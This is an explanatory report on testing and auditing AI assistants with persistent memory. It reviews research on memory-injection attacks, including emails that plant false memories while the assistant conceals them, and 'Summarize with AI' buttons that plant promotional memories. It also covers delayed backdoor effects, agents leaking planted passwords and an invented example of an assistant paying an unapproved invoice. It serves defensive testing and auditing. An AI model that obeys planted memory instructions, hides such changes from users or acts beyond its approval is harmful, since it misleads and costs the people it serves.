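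When the later request was related to the planted memory, the attack's overall success rate was 41–74% for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model, and 3–66% for agent tasks. For unrelated requests, it was at most 5%, so a tester who plants a false memory about exports and then asks for a soup recipe will probably see nothing wrong.

These measured rates are safer to use than the product of the separate rates. Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.4 on related agent tasks gives 79%, which is higher than the 66% the paper reports for the most vulnerable model, possibly because the memories that are easiest to plant aren't the ones models are most likely to act on.

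The researchers took 25 attacks that had succeeded in their main tests and tried them by hand on the live websites of ChatGPT and Claude. On each site, 24 of the 25 created the false memory. This shows that simulated results can carry over to real products, but the 96% success rate doesn't apply to all attacks, because these had been picked for having already worked. The researchers tested only whether the memory was injected, not what the assistants did later.

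The MemGhost attack also tries to hide the injection from the user. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a single email that plants a false memory without the assistant mentioning it. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the memory, gave no sign of this in its reply, and acted on it in a later session.

The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against the personal agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. Each success covers the whole chain, so these rates don't need to be multiplied across steps. With only 56 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 76–94% for OpenClaw and 59–82% for the Claude Code agent.

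MemGhost's success rates rest on the assumption that users don't read the agent's memory files or watch its tool use. This is realistic for many people, especially when the agent checks their inbox on a schedule while they sleep. A user who had to approve every new memory would be much harder to fool.

Memory injection is also hard to detect by checking one step at a time, because its effects can be delayed. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher who worked with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some agents behaved normally for much of the interaction before the effects appeared. A test that ends when the assistant finishes reading a malicious document could miss these effects.

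### Planted recommendations and real-world use

The best evidence of memory injection outside research is of attempts by ordinary companies. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

Many of the links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy.

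The text from these buttons reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, unlike text in a malicious document. An assistant that distrusts instructions in web pages may still obey it, because saving a memory at the user's request is normal behavior. A test that covers only documents and emails would therefore miss these buttons.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants later recommended the companies. The effects varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Because the sample came from email, it may also have missed many buttons that appear only on websites.

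Readers who clicked had asked for a summary, not a lasting change to their assistant's advice, though the companies could argue that this is just a new form of search engine marketing and that readers chose to click. The harm may be small if a recipe site gets an extra recommendation, but it is more serious if someone asks about a symptom a month later and the assistant favors a clinic because of a forgotten click. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site might also trust comments that strangers have posted there.

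Setting up such a button takes little skill because free software and website plugins are available. Even so, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory injection broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers.

This fits Microsoft's findings, since every case in its report involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. But Kasabji also noted that an attack may leave no malware, stolen password or compromised account for normal security tools to find. Some attacks may so far have gone unnoticed, especially if the user has not yet made the request that the planted memory was written to influence.

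## Re-testing the assistant with memory in place

Ordinary and planted memories can both change an assistant's replies, so an assistant that does well with empty memory stores still needs testing with full ones. If its unsafe replies increase over a few months of use as its memory grows, the increase may have causes other than memory.

### Why a rising count can mislead

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, demonstrated this with emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They had an assistant work through one mailbox of 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. The running total of unsafe replies rose as the assistant's memory filled, but it also rose for a copy of the assistant without memory.

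A running total can only go up, and these totals also reflected changes in the emails, which arrived faster and dealt with more sensitive subjects as Enron approached collapse. The assistant with memory did give more unsafe replies than the one without, but the totals can't show whether a bigger memory store made the assistant less safe.

The same could happen with an accountant's assistant, which probably gets more questions about hiding income in April than in November. A tester who compared the two months could mistake the effect of tax season for an effect of the assistant's memory.

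### Snapshots and fixed probes

To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the requests the same and changed only the store. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the memory states to test, such as the store after 200, 400 and 600 interactions.
2. Build each state by resetting the assistant and replaying that many interactions, then freeze the result as a memory snapshot.
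3. Send the same probes to every snapshot in read-only mode, so that no probe enters the store.
4. Run the memory-free baseline for each probe, with the same model and settings.
5. Compare each pair of replies and count the memory-induced violations.

Let U(x, ℓ) be 1 if the reply to probe x after ℓ interactions is a memory-induced violation, and 0 if it isn't. With n probes, the memory-induced violation rate is

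q(ℓ) = [U(x₁, ℓ) + U(x₂, ℓ) + … + U(xₙ, ℓ)] / n

Suppose a tester sends 40 probes to a snapshot taken after 1,000 interactions and gets 16 unsafe replies. Three of those 16 probes also get an unsafe reply without memory, and in one other case the unsafe content doesn't come from the memory store. That leaves 12 memory-induced violations, so q(1,000) = 12/40 = 0.3.

This rate measures only the harm that memory adds. Memory can also make replies safer, as the added biographies often did in Yildirim's tests. A tester should therefore report how many probes got an unsafe reply without memory and a safe one with it, too.

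Chance alone can make replies with and without memory differ, in either direction. If a model answers a probe unsafely 10% of the time regardless of what is in the store, 9% of pairs will have an unsafe reply with memory and a safe one without. Counting only pairs where the unsafe content comes from the store removes many of these false alarms, and repeating each probe several times helps further.

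A snapshot should capture every store in the inventory at the same moment. For the building firm's assistant, that means all six stores in its table, including the search copy of the company documents. The tester also needs to record the versions of the model and the memory software, and the text the product puts around the memories.

The assistant's clock should match the snapshot's date too. If a snapshot from May contains "The user is flying to Oslo next week", testing it with the clock set to November would make a correct memory outdated.

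### What happened as the stores filled up

Al-Tawaha and colleagues applied this procedure to Enron mailboxes and to two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar's office. They compared eight memory designs, using 40 probes at checkpoints 200 interactions apart.

On the synthetic streams, q(ℓ) rose to about 0.3–0.5 for designs that search widely through old material. It stayed flat, often at 0.1–0.2, for a short-term memory that keeps only the latest messages. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, at about 0.05–0.15, but the trend was the same and the designs ranked in the same order.

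Many of the failures were mix-ups that a tired office worker might make. One assistant told a student named James Wong that the enrollment problems of another student, James Wang, had been resolved. Another used an old postal code from memory even though the current email thread contained a correction.

Summaries caused a different kind of error. One employee was due £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and the memory software condensed this to a range of £15,000–25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which appeared in neither original email.

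Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have higher violation rates, although the eight designs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Bensal and colleagues found that summaries produced less sycophancy than extracted facts, so a memory design that reduces one kind of failure may increase another.

To test whether message order mattered, the researchers also shuffled the messages before building the stores, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. The rates for several designs still rose clearly with the amount stored. The main exception was MemTree, which organizes memories in a tree and had much lower rates after the one-by-one shuffle. The amount of stored content therefore seems to matter more than its order.

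A separate experiment tested tool-using agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. Each agent's memory held a note describing a routine task, such as running a health check on a server, and following the note carelessly could expose passwords. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless conversations between developers. They used unique strings as passwords and recorded a violation if one appeared in the agent's reply, a file it wrote or its tool log, so they didn't need a judge to identify violations.

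Violation rates rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the danger. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest.

If length had no effect and each rate were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all seven would rise less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that 1% figure implies because the seven results share the same 20 probes and filler text, so they are not independent. The individual rates are also rough, since GPT-5.4 leveled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw and reached 0.30 on SecLaw, which would be two and six failures if each probe ran once.

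The researchers suggest two explanations for the rise. A longer memory may draw the assistant's attention away from safety instructions, or routine talk about configurations and services may make handling passwords seem normal. Repeating the test with 20,000 tokens of recipes would help distinguish between the two.

### How far to trust the rates

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose their violation-prone probes from harmless requests that had made at least one memory design fail in a pilot run, so a rate of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of ordinary emails would get an unsafe reply.

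If the pilot used full stores, this selection could even create a trend, because it would pick out probes that fail when the store is full. However, a random sample of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

The automated judge also inflated the rates. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and found 81 memory-induced violations. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught all 81 but flagged another 80 pairs by mistake, which raised the measured rate in this sample from 9.5% to 19%. The two still agreed on more than 90% of pairs because most pairs contained no violation and the judge usually labeled those correctly. Agreement can therefore be high even when half of the judge's flags are wrong.

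The judge's flags were correct 62% of the time on the medical stream but only 29% on the registrar stream. If the 29% held throughout the registrar stream, a reported rate of 0.4 would mean a true rate of about 0.12.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every checkpoint, so they can't create an upward trend. This is less certain for the 26 errors in which the judge mistook a user's own data for someone else's, which is more likely once the store contains a lot of that user's data. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with humans because the cases it scores have changed. Having people check the judge at several checkpoints would show whether this happened here. The test with planted passwords doesn't have this problem and also found a rise, so the trend is probably real.

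Some cases are hard even for people to judge. In one paper's example, a student asks about a course taken at a previous college, and the assistant's reply includes the course code from memory. The paper counts this as a breach of confidentiality, but many people would call it good service if the same student had supplied the code earlier.

### Where to get memory states

Synthetic histories expose no real person's data, and the tester knows every fact in them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used them partly to avoid relying only on the Enron emails, which are public and probably in the training data of both the assistants and the judge. But the writer of a synthetic history decides how many easily confused details it contains. The registrar stream includes students with similar names, such as Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston, and an ordinary office might have fewer such pairs.

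Synthetic stores can also be too small. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory injection, combines tasks into histories of up to 60 sessions. It lengthens some histories further by adding harmless conversations before the agent reads the planted text. This avoids the weakness that Sunil and colleagues found in the MINJA tests, where the stores held few genuine records.

Data from consenting users is more realistic than synthetic data. Dash and colleagues collected ChatGPT histories from 80 participants, using people's right under European data protection law to a copy of their personal data. Of the 80 participants, 65 had saved memories, with an average of about 32 each. A synthetic store with 500 saved memories would have been unusual in that group.

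Volunteers may not know what is in the memories they donate. Like Dash and colleagues, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy in ChatGPT, found that users had asked for only about 5% of memory updates, in a sample of 7,051. Volunteers should therefore see their memories before donating them. But if they remove the embarrassing ones, the store loses some of the health and relationship details that matter most for a safety test. Memories also describe partners, patients and colleagues who never agreed to take part. One way to reduce the harm is to run the test where the data is already stored and share only the counts.

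Copies of live stores are the most realistic, because they contain forgotten mistakes, outdated profiles and perhaps planted entries. They also carry the highest privacy risk, since judges and human graders could read notes about people who never volunteered. Removing identifying details reduces this risk but makes the copies less realistic.

A tester should never send probes through the original account. A test request about self-harm could end up in the owner's history, or a safeguard that looks for warning signs across conversations could mistake it for a real cry for help.

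For most testers, it makes sense to use synthetic histories for frequent checks and memory stores from consenting users to estimate how common violations are. Live stores are best left to the company that already holds them, with strict limits on who can read the replies.

### Choosing the probes

To estimate how often users encounter failures, a tester needs a random sample of everyday requests. Prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures reveal them faster, and PS-Bench and MIST provide ready-made sets of such prompts for refusals and sycophancy. The tester should report results from the everyday requests and the failure-prone prompts separately, because a combined average depends mostly on how many of each the tester included.

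Some probes also have to match what is in the store. In the memory injection tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the software retrieved planted memories about agent tasks for only 13–18% of unrelated requests. A standard list of harmful requests might therefore never bring a dangerous entry into the context. The tester should log which entries the software retrieves for each probe, because a safe reply is little evidence about an entry the model never received.

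A probe should also be a request that could plausibly arrive after the snapshot's date. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give an example in which a student asks whether an earlier course meets the entry requirement for CS-450, and the retrieved memory congratulates the student on having completed CS-450. They count the assistant's answer as a violation because it contradicts the memory, but the student may have sent the question before taking the course.

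Keeping some probes secret from the team that builds the assistant also helps. If the developers adjust the memory software until it passes a known set of 40 probes, a good score on those probes is no longer strong evidence of how the assistant will handle other requests.

### How many probes and how many stores

For a violation rate p measured with n independent probes, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

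p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 40 probes and a rate of 0.3, the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.44, so a single measurement of that size can't distinguish a rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4. Comparisons between checkpoints are more precise when the same probes run at each one, because differences in probe difficulty largely cancel out.

If no probe finds a violation, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is too narrow. A better 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of independent probes. For 300 probes, that bound is 1%.

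Comparing two versions of an assistant takes more probes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, each independent group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 5% and 10%, this gives about 430 probes per group. Running the same probes with and without memory can require fewer. Suppose 3% of probes get an unsafe reply both times, 7% only with memory, and 2% only without. The overall rates are still 10% with memory and 5% without, but about 280 probes, each run twice, are enough.

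All these calculations assume that the results are independent, but results from the same store usually aren't. If someone's memories make an assistant too agreeable about money, several financial probes may fail together. The gap between Deborah and Evan, two simulated users in PS-Bench, may be partly due to this.

Statisticians describe this with a within-store correlation ρ. It is 0 if two results from one store are no more alike than results from different stores, and 1 if every probe of a store gives the same result. With m probes per store, n probes are worth about

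n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The table shows what this does to a budget of 2,000 probes if ρ is 0.2.

| Stores | Probes per store | Equivalent independent probes | Approximate upper bound if no reply is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 96 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 417 | 0.7% |
| 400 | 5 | 1,111 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% |

With 100 stores, even an unlimited number of probes would give no more information than 500 independent ones. Recruiting more volunteers therefore helps more than writing more probes. The 0.2 is only an example, and a pilot test can estimate the real value. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, can calculate sample sizes and account for this kind of clustering.

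The 40-probe interval also doesn't account for differences between medical practices, because every probe of the medical stream used the history of the same invented practice. It accounts only for the choice of probes. Another practice's records might cause far more or far fewer mix-ups.

### Finding the entry responsible

After counting the violations, the tester needs to know which entries caused them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues looked for a passage in the retrieved text that matched the unsafe part of the reply. This works well for a leaked name or date, but less well for a memory such as "The user is impatient", which can change a tool's settings without any of its words appearing in the reply.

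A more direct method is to remove one retrieved entry at a time and run the probe again. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent with one memory that looks suspicious but is harmless, and another that looks normal but makes the agent send the payment to an attacker. Only neutralizing the second prevents the harm, so a tester who judged the memories by their wording would blame the wrong one.

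Removing one entry at a time takes one extra run per retrieved entry, or several if the replies vary. With ten entries and five repeats, that is 50 runs per violation. When an assistant pastes its whole store into the context, the tester can instead remove half of the entries at a time. Among 256 entries, the tester can find a single entry that causes the violation in eight rounds.

If a saved memory and the user profile both contain the same false fact, deleting it from only one may not change the assistant's behavior, so the tester has to remove related entries together.

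### Probes that end up in the store

Read-only mode is easy to get wrong, and if the assistant can still save memories during the test, early probes affect later ones. For example, the assistant might refuse a first probe, "How can I hide income from the tax office?", but save the memory "The user wants to hide income." It then has reason to distrust the user and may refuse more of the later probes about money. This makes the product look safer than it is, and the results depend on the order of the probes.

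The safest approach is to start each probe from a fresh copy of the snapshot and check afterwards that the store hasn't changed. A fresh copy helps even when a probe only reads entries, because some memory software ranks recently retrieved entries higher, which can affect the next search.

An outside tester can't freeze the memory stores of a product like ChatGPT. A temporary chat with access to existing memories is probably the closest substitute. To check that nothing is saved from a temporary chat, the tester can mention a made-up fact in one and ask about it in a later conversation. Background processes may still rewrite the store between probes, so the tester can repeat the first few probes at the end. Clearly different replies suggest that the store has changed.

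### Effects that appear several sessions later

Read-only probes measure how the assistant behaves with its current memory, so they can't detect when a note saved during today's conversation will cause harm next week. To detect this, the tester needs to run whole sequences of sessions with saving switched on, using a disposable copy of the memory store.

University of Calgary researchers studied 2,614 simulated attacks. Their article, reprinted by Stuff, describes four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks in particular could pass tests that looked only at individual steps.

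The risk also didn't always rise steadily. In some attacks, the agent's behavior looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack developed. A tester who saw that improvement might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. The article gives no success rates, and simulated attacks can't show how often real ones happen, but the delay alone makes a one-step test unreliable.

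Suppose a supplier's email gets the building firm's assistant to remember "Invoices from this supplier are already approved." On Monday, the assistant summarizes the email correctly. It works normally for the next week. The following Wednesday, an invoice for £18,000 arrives and the assistant pays it without asking anyone. The assistant would pass a test that scored only Monday's summary.

A better test continues until the relevant request arrives, and the tester records what the assistant saved, retrieved and did in each session. The tester then runs the same sequence without the planted sentence. If the assistant pays the invoice in both versions, the memory isn't the cause.

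Testing with sequences takes many sessions, because each sequence counts as a single result. To show that the failure rate is below about 1%, a tester needs 300 independent sequences without a failure. If each sequence has ten sessions, that is 3,000 sessions.

### When the judge changes

If a tester repeats the procedure six months later with a newer judge, a different violation rate could come from a change in the assistant or in the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals to measure how much a new version can affect scores.

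When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge, 93% of the scores were identical, and 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed. The new version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading only those might not have noticed the problem. Newer judges weren't reliably stricter, since the new Qwen model was clearly more lenient than the old one.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known examples before relying on it. The first check is whether the scores still separate good work from bad, and a judge that gives almost everything the same score shouldn't be used. The second is whether the ranking has changed, in which case the old work needs new scores. The last is whether only the average has moved, which can be corrected.

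*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to continuous monitoring. The current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of examples that people have labeled. Because the examples and labels never change, a shift in the scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

Li also tested the common practice of running a new significance test after every score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the cases where nothing had changed, because the small chance of a false alarm in each test adds up over hundreds of tests.

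Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and gains more with each surprising score. If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how often someone checks. Li raises the 20-unit threshold when monitoring several measures at once.

For an assistant with memory, the labeled examples should include the retrieved text as well as the replies, and come from both small and large memory stores. The tester should also save every reply from the original test. If a new judge's scores still agree with the human labels, the tester can use it to score the old and new replies together, so both tests use the same standard.

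## Auditing what a memory store contains

An auditor who reads the memory store may find a planted instruction before the user makes the request that would trigger it. Tracing a bad reply to the entry that caused it only works after something has gone wrong.

### The steps of an audit

An audit has five steps:

1. Export every entry from every store in the inventory, including profiles and shared notes.
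2. Record each entry's provenance, which means where the text came from, when the software saved it and whether the user confirmed it.
3. Sort the entries into facts, preferences, beliefs, instructions and sensitive data. Some entries need two labels.
4. Look for entries that contradict each other.
5. Trace each suspicious entry to the message, file or web page it came from, and search the other stores for copies.

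Sorting entries by type helps because each type raises a different question. A fact may be out of date, a preference may apply only at work, and the assistant may have already corrected a belief. The auditor needs to know who wrote an instruction, and sensitive data may not belong in the store even if it is correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in AI agents, also recommends noting whether an entry later played a part in an important decision, and an auditor with only an hour could start with the entries that did.

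Contradictions between entries are, on their own, a weak sign that some were planted. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked an assistant with MINJA, then removed the entries that most contradicted similar ones. The attack's success rate fell only from 70% to 58% with GPT-4o, and it rose from 50% to 58% with GPT-4o-mini. A combined method, which also replayed each bad answer with one entry missing, reduced both rates to zero, but it needs a bad answer to start from. It also stopped working well once planted entries made up a quarter of the store, which Tan and colleagues attributed to the planted entries supporting each other.

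Users can trace ChatGPT's saved memories through their data export. Dash and colleagues used the links in these exports to trace each memory to the user message just before it, then had GPT-4o judge how well the memory matched what the user had said. GPT-4o rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some memories got low ratings because GPT-4o didn't have access to files the user had uploaded, so a memory without a visible origin isn't necessarily false. A profile written from many conversations is harder to trace because no single message produced it.

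### What an export leaves out

An auditor can't assume the export is complete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) opened accounts with five assistants for two invented people, each with 83 personal details, and mentioned those details in ordinary conversations. They then deleted the chats but kept the memories, and compared each assistant's memory page with its answers to a direct question about each detail.

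| Assistant | Details visible on the memory page | Details recovered by direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% |

Asking once can also miss stored details. ChatGPT gave the right value in only 35% of its replies to the direct questions, so many details came out on some attempts and not on others. When asked directly, Copilot replied that it did not know a user's date of birth, but it gave the date in reply to a different kind of prompt.

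The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right value in 26.7% of its replies, including details that would be hard to guess, such as ulcerative colitis. The rate was below 1% for Gemini and Claude. Copilot's was 23.8%, but only 1.9% in a second version of the test, where the details came from pasted text. Because the results vary this much, the test needs repeating with more than two invented people. Some of the data might also have disappeared after a longer wait, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread.

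### What real users' stores contain

An auditor is likely to find that the model wrote most entries without an explicit request. This was true of about 95% of entries in each of two studies of donated ChatGPT histories.

Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of entries. In 7%, the data belonged to the special categories that European law protects most strictly, such as health and religion. They also found that 52% of all entries described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Many entries in a real store will therefore be harder to check than a name or an address.

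*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* covers 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and reports health information in 41% of memory entries. That figure is misleading, because most of those entries contained only background details such as age, gender or occupation. The share falls to about 7% if only symptoms, stigmatized conditions, medical identifiers and places of care are counted. The classifier that labeled the health information also rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk, which is hard to reconcile with the 41%.

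ChatGPT sometimes stored a passing symptom as a lasting condition. One entry described a persistent dry cough and a slight fever in the evenings. The entry may have been accurate when ChatGPT saved it, but a year later it could make the assistant treat a healthy person as ill. Entries about symptoms therefore need to be dated and rechecked.

Both studies covered only entries written with ChatGPT's memory tool, before the June 2026 version of dreaming. They don't show what the background profile contains.

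### Scoring entries for risk

A long list of entries needs some order of priority. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 article for the security company Forcepoint, proposes giving each entry a risk score based on five signals:

- The source: an unknown web page is riskier than a company's own documentation.
- Wording that directs future behavior, such as "from now on" (30 points).
- A contact, company or web domain that the organization hasn't dealt with before (30 points).
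- A contradiction with an existing entry (40 points).
- A sensitive subject, such as bank details or suppliers (20 points).

The software would reject a high-scoring entry, hold it back, mark it as untrusted or ask the user about it. These signals fit the attacks seen so far, and an auditor can apply them by hand. But Forcepoint sells security products, and the article gives no error rates. Faizan offers the code only as a proof of concept, and harmless entries that it would block are easy to find. The code uses a simpler scale with a cut-off of 50, on which an entry gets 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed it and another 25 if it contains a word such as "support", "contact" or "booking". Because users rarely confirm entries, "The user wants to support her brother through his divorce" would usually count as risky.

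In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured error rates for a filter in the author's own memory software. The full version caught 83.2% of instructions hidden in outside content. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-looking words, compared with 42.8% for a widely used detector from ProtectAI. The 1.5% false-alarm rate in the abstract is for a simpler version, which caught only 62% of hidden instructions.

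The same filter then screened 360 false statements written as ordinary conversation and caught none of them. In one, the assistant tells the user they have 15 Spotify playlists when they have 20. When these entries made up 1.2% of the store, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. No word in the playlist entry marks it as false, so a filter would need the real number to catch it. An auditor reading the export would need it too, but could ask the user or open Spotify.

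Deleting everything that came from outside would be a poor solution. In another test, which involved no attack, Karunanidhi labelled the entries containing the right answers as untrusted and ranked untrusted entries so low that the software never retrieved them. Accuracy dropped from 86% to 4%.

### When a change of mind looks like an attack

Suppose a memory store records that a user likes detailed technical explanations, and a new entry six weeks later records that the user wants short summaries with no code. The same wording could appear because the user became a manager or because an attacker hid the sentence in a document, hoping that the user would stop checking the code.

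Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on what simple rules can do here. Take any rule that looks only at which channel an entry came through and how long ago something last confirmed the old preference. Its two error rates must satisfy

planted entries accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

δ measures how differently planted and genuine entries are distributed over those two features. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In a set of matched pairs, the researchers estimated δ at about 0.34, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66%. A filter that accepted only entries from the user's own messages let in 20.8% of the planted entries and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones, for a total of 66.4%, almost exactly the minimum. Making such a rule stricter or looser only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

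CAPTURE, their alternative, also uses the history of the user's preferences. For each new claim, a trained model chooses one of six actions: keep the old preference, add the new one, limit it to one setting, replace the old one, hold the claim back, or ask the user. It may ask about once in every 12 interactions. The software drops a held-back claim after about 14 days if nothing supports it.

The researchers tested CAPTURE on 480 synthetic histories that contained both genuine changes and attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted preference affected a reply.

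| | Provenance filter | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, all types | 20.0% | 11.5% |
| Planted in an outside document | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Planted in a summary | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Planted in text that the user pasted in | 43.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacks reworded to get past CAPTURE | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Genuine changes followed | 74.1% | 83.5% |

Provenance alone did better against outside documents, where the channel reveals the attack. It also did slightly better against the reworded attacks, but that difference could be due to chance. It did badly against pasted text, which arrives through the user's own channel even though someone else wrote it.

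CAPTURE's advantage may be smaller outside its own benchmark. When the researchers planted attacks in the histories of 40 real people, 12% succeeded against CAPTURE and 15% against the provenance filter, and the margins of error overlapped widely. On the benchmark, a more conventional model trained on the same labelled examples came fairly close to CAPTURE, allowing 15.9% of attacks and following 82.1% of genuine changes, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training examples rather than CAPTURE's design.

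An auditor can borrow two ideas from this work. The first is to record whether the user typed a sentence or pasted it, since "from the user" covers both. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, pasting in text that contained words like "remember" raised the share of details that Copilot stored from 39.8% to 65.1%. The second is to ask the user, who has information that isn't in the store. CAPTURE's limit on interruptions doesn't apply to an audit, so the auditor can ask about every doubtful entry.

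### An audit of six entries

The following entries are invented. They come from the assistant of an estimator at the building firm, who has agreed to the audit.

| | Entry | Source | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The user lives in York" | The user typed it in March | Fact | Keep, and delete an older entry that says Leeds |
| 2 | "The user wants cost estimates without the working" | Text that the user pasted in May | Preference | Ask the user |
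| 3 | "The user thinks treated timber can't rot" | An April chat in which the assistant corrected this | Belief | Delete, or add the correction |
| 4 | "Slatewise is the most trusted roofing supplier" | A "Summarize with AI" button in June | Instruction | Planted: delete, and search for copies |
| 5 | "The user has bipolar disorder" | The model's guess, after a question about a brother's lithium tablets | Sensitive data | False: delete |
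| 6 | "The user runs 10 km every morning" | The user typed it in February | Fact | Keep |

Entry 4 is worded as a fact, but the auditor finds the instruction behind it by tracing the entry to the message that the button filled in. The log lists the user as the sender of that message. Microsoft lists links that can fill in messages this way for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and Grok.

Entry 2 is the hard case from the previous section. If the sentence came from a supplier's email, the supplier may have wanted estimates that nobody could check. If it came from the estimator's own notes, it is a normal preference. The auditor can't tell the source from the entry but could find out by asking the estimator.

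Entry 6 passes every check because it is true, current and useful, came from the user, and scores no points on Faizan's scale. Then the estimator asks, "My left calf has been swollen and warm since yesterday's flight. What should I do?"

Without the memory, a good assistant would mention a possible blood clot and advise the estimator to get medical help that day. With it, the assistant might blame the morning runs and suggest ice and a few days' rest. If there is a clot, that advice could be fatal. But the memory would improve an answer about running shoes or breakfast, so deleting it would make the assistant less useful without correcting any mistake in the store.

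### The pairing of entry and request

In the calf example, the harm comes from combining an entry with a particular request. The chance of an unsafe reply, V(x, r), depends on both the request x and the stored text r, but someone reading the store sees only r. Even a planted entry may affect only certain requests. In one of the attacks that Tan and colleagues studied, the planted rule affected only questions containing the word "food".

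Jarin and colleagues found another example of this in Gemini. Details such as a blood type or home address may be correct and properly stored, but they became a privacy breach when Gemini put them in emails to other people. Given prompts designed to draw the details out, Gemini leaked 59 of the 83 at least once.

A careful auditor could foresee some of these pairings. A doctor reading entry 6 might well think of leg pain. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly as entries are added. In the study by Dash and colleagues, participants who had saved memories had about 32 each. If the software retrieves three entries at a time, a store of that size can produce 4,960 different sets, and each set could be retrieved with any request the user makes, so nobody can check every combination by reading.

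A content audit can therefore find planted text and entries that are false, outdated or too private, but it can't show how the assistant will behave. That requires tests with actual requests. To help build those tests, the auditor can write down, for each entry that stays in the store, the request that would make it most harmful and add that request to the probes. For entry 6, that would be the question about the swollen calf.

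### Who should carry out the audit

Users are the best judges of whether an entry is true and whether they have changed their minds, and they can read their own entries without giving up privacy. But they may see only part of the store, and they can't easily confirm that a deletion has worked. Participants interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) doubted that deleting anything had a real effect, and tests by Jarin and colleagues suggest they were partly right.

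The company that runs the assistant can see the whole store and its logs, so it can notice patterns across users. If the same sentence praising a clinic appears in 4,000 people's memories within a week, someone probably planted it, although each person would see only one harmless-looking entry. An automated search can find such repeats without any employee reading the notes. However, the company usually doesn't know which personal facts are true, and it has a reason to play down embarrassing findings. An employer has an even weaker claim to read the entries. The building firm, for example, has good reason to check its shared project notes for planted suppliers, but no good reason to learn about the estimator's brother.

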